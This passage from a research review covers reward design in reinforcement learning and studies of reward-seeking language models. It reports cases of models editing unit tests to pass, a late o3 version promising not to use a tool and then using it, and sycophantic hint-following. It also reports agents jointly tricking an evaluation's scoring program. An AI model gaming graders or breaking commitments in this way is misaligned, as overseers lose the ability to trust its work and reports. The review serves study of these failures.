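The RLVR model's calibration error of 0.37 matched its error rate, which is what happens when stated confidence is near 100% on every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On other questions, RLVR made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the original calibration error. The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point. A separate model trained to estimate confidence did nearly as well as the calibration reward on the familiar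 questions, but this approach required running two models.

The experiment measured a number that the model wrote after its answer. It didn't test whether the answers themselves sounded less certain or whether people relied on them more wisely.

The reward is also weak on very hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of only 0.0025, hardly more than giving up. As a result, when Chandak and colleagues used the same reward for forecasting, the policy answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which is honest but gives it little chance to learn. They then added an extra point for a correct answer, which raises the average for a 5% chance to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved without worsening calibration. Rewarding accuracy alone had produced such poor confidence estimates that stating zero confidence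 every time would have scored better.

### Correct work with other faults

Calibration adds one quality to the reward, but people care about many others that no program checks. Gupta and Joshi note that a better judge can't fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. Adding tests has the same limit, because it catches more broken programs but doesn't make the code easier to read.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter model to correct faulty programs without rewriting them from scratch, but rewarded it only for passing the tests. The model learned to rewrite whole functions anyway. The new code worked, but a programmer who wanted a small repair would have to review all of it. The tests could not penalize this fault, which a reader would notice at once.

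Their remedy is a second model, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell the policy's outputs from human ones. The reward is

$$R = c \times D$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output passes the check and $D$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a person wrote it. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick that becomes common in the policy's outputs becomes a sign of machine authorship and loses its value. The method raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR, while the size of the edits stayed close to that of human repairs.

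The discriminator scores a repair from its text, so $D$ is an impression, and the policy gets more reward when the discriminator mistakes its repair for a human's. Multiplying by $c$ limits the harm, because a human-looking repair that fails its tests gets no reward. Using the discriminator alone as the reward kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

In another task, the check was easy to cheat. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, containing the tests, unchanged. With the tests as the only reward, it learned to edit them, and it cheated to get its reward in more than 96% of cases. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent this. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy increased from 20% to 60%. The discriminator saw only the two returned files, so a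 person who opened the test file could have noticed the cheating too.

Multiplying the two scores was essential. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, the policy still earned the point for passing if it edited the test file, even if the discriminator recognised the edited file as the policy's work.

The method needs good examples to imitate. In the puzzle task, another model had written the examples, and 10% of them cheated by editing the tests. If most had, this would have looked normal to the discriminator. Developers also have to choose what the discriminator sees. When it was given full stories in a writing task, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. It worked better with short summaries of plot, style and tone.

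The writing task had no real check, so both parts of the reward were impressions. One part was another language model's verdict on whether the policy's story was better than a human one. After training on those verdicts alone, more than half the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the other part, the discriminator, kept the stories more varied and closer to human writing, and raised the share that a different, stronger judge preferred to human stories from 2% to 22%.

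## What models learn about being graded

Each of the tricks described so far worked on a particular judge or check. A policy could also learn to work out what its *grader* (any judge or check that supplies a score) will reward, and then produce that. This more general strategy would work with answer keys, hidden tests and human readers.

### Aiming at the score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

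Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how anyone will score it, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as that earns the reward. OpenAI also uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, points out that a model could reason about its grader and then decide to ignore it.

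Suppose training includes maths problems with an answer key, programming tasks with hidden tests, and essays judged by another model. A reward-seeking model would solve the maths problems and put each answer where the checking program reads it. It would guess which cases the tests cover and what kind of essay the judge scores highly. Replacing a judge with a check removes the reward for persuasion, but the model can still gain reward by predicting what the check examines.

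If the grader is accurate, the right answer scores highest, so a reward-seeker and a model that tries to do the task well produce the same outputs, and training favours neither. If the grader makes mistakes that the reward-seeker can predict, the reward-seeker scores higher. Reward-seeking therefore does well under almost any reward, as long as the model can infer what the grader rewards and the extra reasoning doesn't hurt its performance much.

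A model can earn high rewards without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on when reward-seeking should emerge, gives the extreme example of a policy that memorizes a good action for every training task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that focusing on reward alone overlooks related motivations that may be at least as plausible.

A reward-seeking model has no reason to do what its developers intended when the grader is missing or easy to fool. Safety tests may not reveal this, because a model that seeks high scores will try to pass them. Training against bad behaviour may also fail if it teaches the model which situations are graded without changing its aim.

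### Teaching o3 opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't reliably reveal reward seeking either, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

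Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents. These included style guides, news articles and academic papers, all written as though some claim about a grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the models couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation.

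Most of the claims were about harmless programming style choices, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. Teaching a single preference gave misleading results. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

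The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs that contain comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Logits make the comparison fairer when one copy already writes comprehensions nearly all the time, because a share close to 100% has little room to rise.

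Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They formed all six possible pairs from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. For each pair, they combined three style features with two opposed sets of beliefs, so they fine-tuned 36 copies of each version.

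Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents' contents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

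The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
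|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The formula above gives a gap in the grader's favour of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

In one attempt, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the unit tests fail, and that its answers were usually graded on whether tests passed. It promised not to use the tool, then used it.

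The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. In the early version, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who the documents said valued it.

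### How reliable the measurement is

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it was right about the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership, but suggested that the copy trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader.

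They attribute this to the training of that copy, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the copy had moved towards the user. This is plausible, but it makes a change in the gap better evidence than the gap's size. Small differences between the documents about each party could shift every gap by a similar amount, which can't explain why the gap grew during the o3 run.

The evidence for this growth comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short, simple programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not reproduce the growth.

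The result comes from one person's project for a training course, and the method takes a lot of adjustment. Højmark and colleagues had warned that when it finds nothing in a new model, the cause could be badly prepared documents. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every run of RLVR makes a model seek reward. It seems at odds with an earlier finding that Olmo 3 sided with users' opinions more often after RLVR, but a model can become more agreeable without becoming more attentive to its grader.

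### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Developers don't pay a model for thinking about its grader, but the habit can spread if outputs that show it earn more. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how common a trait is from one generation to the next. Let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows a trait, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the policy's outputs. Let $\omega$ be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

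$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term is positive when outputs with the trait become more probable. The second term measures changes in an output's own score on the trait. It is zero for any trait a reader can see in the text, because the same text always has the same score.

Suppose one output in five discusses the grader, and an update multiplies the probability of those outputs by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95. The covariance between discussing the grader and the multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.2 - 0.2 = 0.04$, so the share of outputs that discuss the grader rises from 20% to 24%. Discussing the grader only has to appear in the outputs that training made more likely, even if it did not cause their higher rewards.

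The equation is true by definition, and $\omega$ is known only after the update, so the equation can't predict which traits will spread. Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely matched the changes they measured, which confirms their sampling method more than it tests a theory.

Their experiment is more informative about verified outcomes. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the share of correct hints varied between runs. They then tested each model on 512 questions with two different wrong hints, to see whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

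Agreement with the hints spread because it was an easy way to match the answer key, which did not reward agreement itself, and it persisted when the hints became false. This is one possible explanation for why Olmo 3 came to agree with users more, although nobody has shown that its training contained useful hints. Soubki and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, but a weak model that copies a hint may be using it as evidence rather than trying to please anyone.

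### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Guessing what the grader wants can help a model on any task, unlike following hints, which helps only where there are hints. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many *environments* (kinds of task together with their graders).

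A simplified calculation, separate from Apollo's framework, shows why variety in training environments could matter. In the second section's example, the odds of using a successful trick grew by a factor of about 1.18 per round. Over 60 rounds in one environment, the odds would grow about 20,000-fold. If developers divide the same 60 rounds among 20 environments, the odds of using a trick that works in only one of them grow for three rounds, by a factor of about 1.6. The odds of using a strategy that works in all of them, and carries over perfectly from one to the next, grow for all 60 rounds. Even if those odds began at 1 to 10,000, they would end at about 2 to 1.

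Real strategies don't carry over perfectly between environments. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model where a policy can approach each task with or without thinking about reward, and gets better at whichever approach it uses. In simulations, a greater variety of environments led to reward-seeking if thinking about reward gave the policy an advantage on average and that advantage transferred between environments at least as well as ordinary skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it took.

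These conditions may not hold. One reader of the essay objects that arithmetic also transfers well but is unrelated to reward-seeking, so varied training might mainly strengthen honest general skills. Another reader suggests that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in each environment, a policy may gain more by improving that skill directly. The essay's model treats reward-seeking and ordinary skill as unrelated, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic, and the model has not yet been tested on language models.

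### When the training rewards cheating

A reward-seeker can gain the most when the grader rewards something the developers did not want. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to cheat in these environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

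Højmark and colleagues attribute the spread to the models learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Another explanation is that a model learns from its own cheating to see itself as a system that ignores its developers' wishes. On that view, the harm depends on whether the model believes the shortcut is forbidden.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that such shortcuts are acceptable, so taking one no longer conflicts with its instructions. The reward stays the same and the model may still learn to cheat, but developers aim to stop it from learning to disobey. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that can still leave a model with undesirable behaviour.

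Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work outside Anthropic's production training. A prompt that asked the model to "please hack" produced the highest average misalignment rate in their tests, which seems to contradict the Anthropic result. But a reader of the study noted that the rates were low on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were fairly wide.

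Højmark and colleagues' measure gives more direct evidence that learning to cheat can make a model attend to its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they could edit the unit tests, and both learned to edit them. The table shows the average difference in the use of comprehensions between copies taught that the grader favoured comprehensions and copies taught that it favoured loops.

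| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents said nothing about editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests can't explain why the models changed their programming style. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the relative sizes of the two models' changes. However, the trained models were compared with the original models. A copy given the same amount of training on tests it couldn't edit would show how much of the increase came from cheating and how much from reinforcement learning of any kind.

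Deployed-scale agents have shown a similar interest in their graders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood into an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents worked together for days to trick the scoring program. In August 2026, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This conclusion doesn't identify the training that produced the motive.

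### The missing run with a judge

The experiments on o3, gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's coding environments all concern training on results. None includes a matched run in which the same model learned from a judge's impressions, so they can't show which kind of signal does more to make a model seek reward.

Earlier experiments suggest that judges can have this effect too. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to pick out the few users who would reward harmful replies. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the policy trained by a judge alone began to write comments in the judge's voice, and its tricks carried over easily to new problems. But a policy could learn either behaviour as a habit, without generally aiming to please whoever scores it. Nobody changed those models' beliefs about the judge to test whether their behaviour would change too.

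Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment would be a good setting for this test because it applied both kinds of signal to the same starting model. Researchers could teach copies of each trained policy opposite beliefs about the grader, measure how differently the copies behave, and compare that difference between policies. The documents used to teach these beliefs would need to describe both kinds of grader, since a policy trained on a reader's judgments might not respond to claims about a program that runs tests.

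It is hard to predict how much either kind of training teaches a model to reason about its grader. A judge's tastes may vary from prompt to prompt, which would reward the model for working them out. But if the judge has the same weaknesses on every prompt, a fixed persuasive style would score just as well, and the model would not need to think about the judge. With an exact answer key, the model can usually score well only by solving the problem. Hidden tests leave it more to guess about, and what it has to guess changes with each task.

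If training on checks produces reward-seeking, the effects could extend to work that no check covers. A reward-seeking model has an incentive to get an answer right when it predicts that a program will test the answer. When someone asks for advice and will rate the reply on sight, the same model has an incentive to make the reply look good, even if its training never used anyone's impressions.
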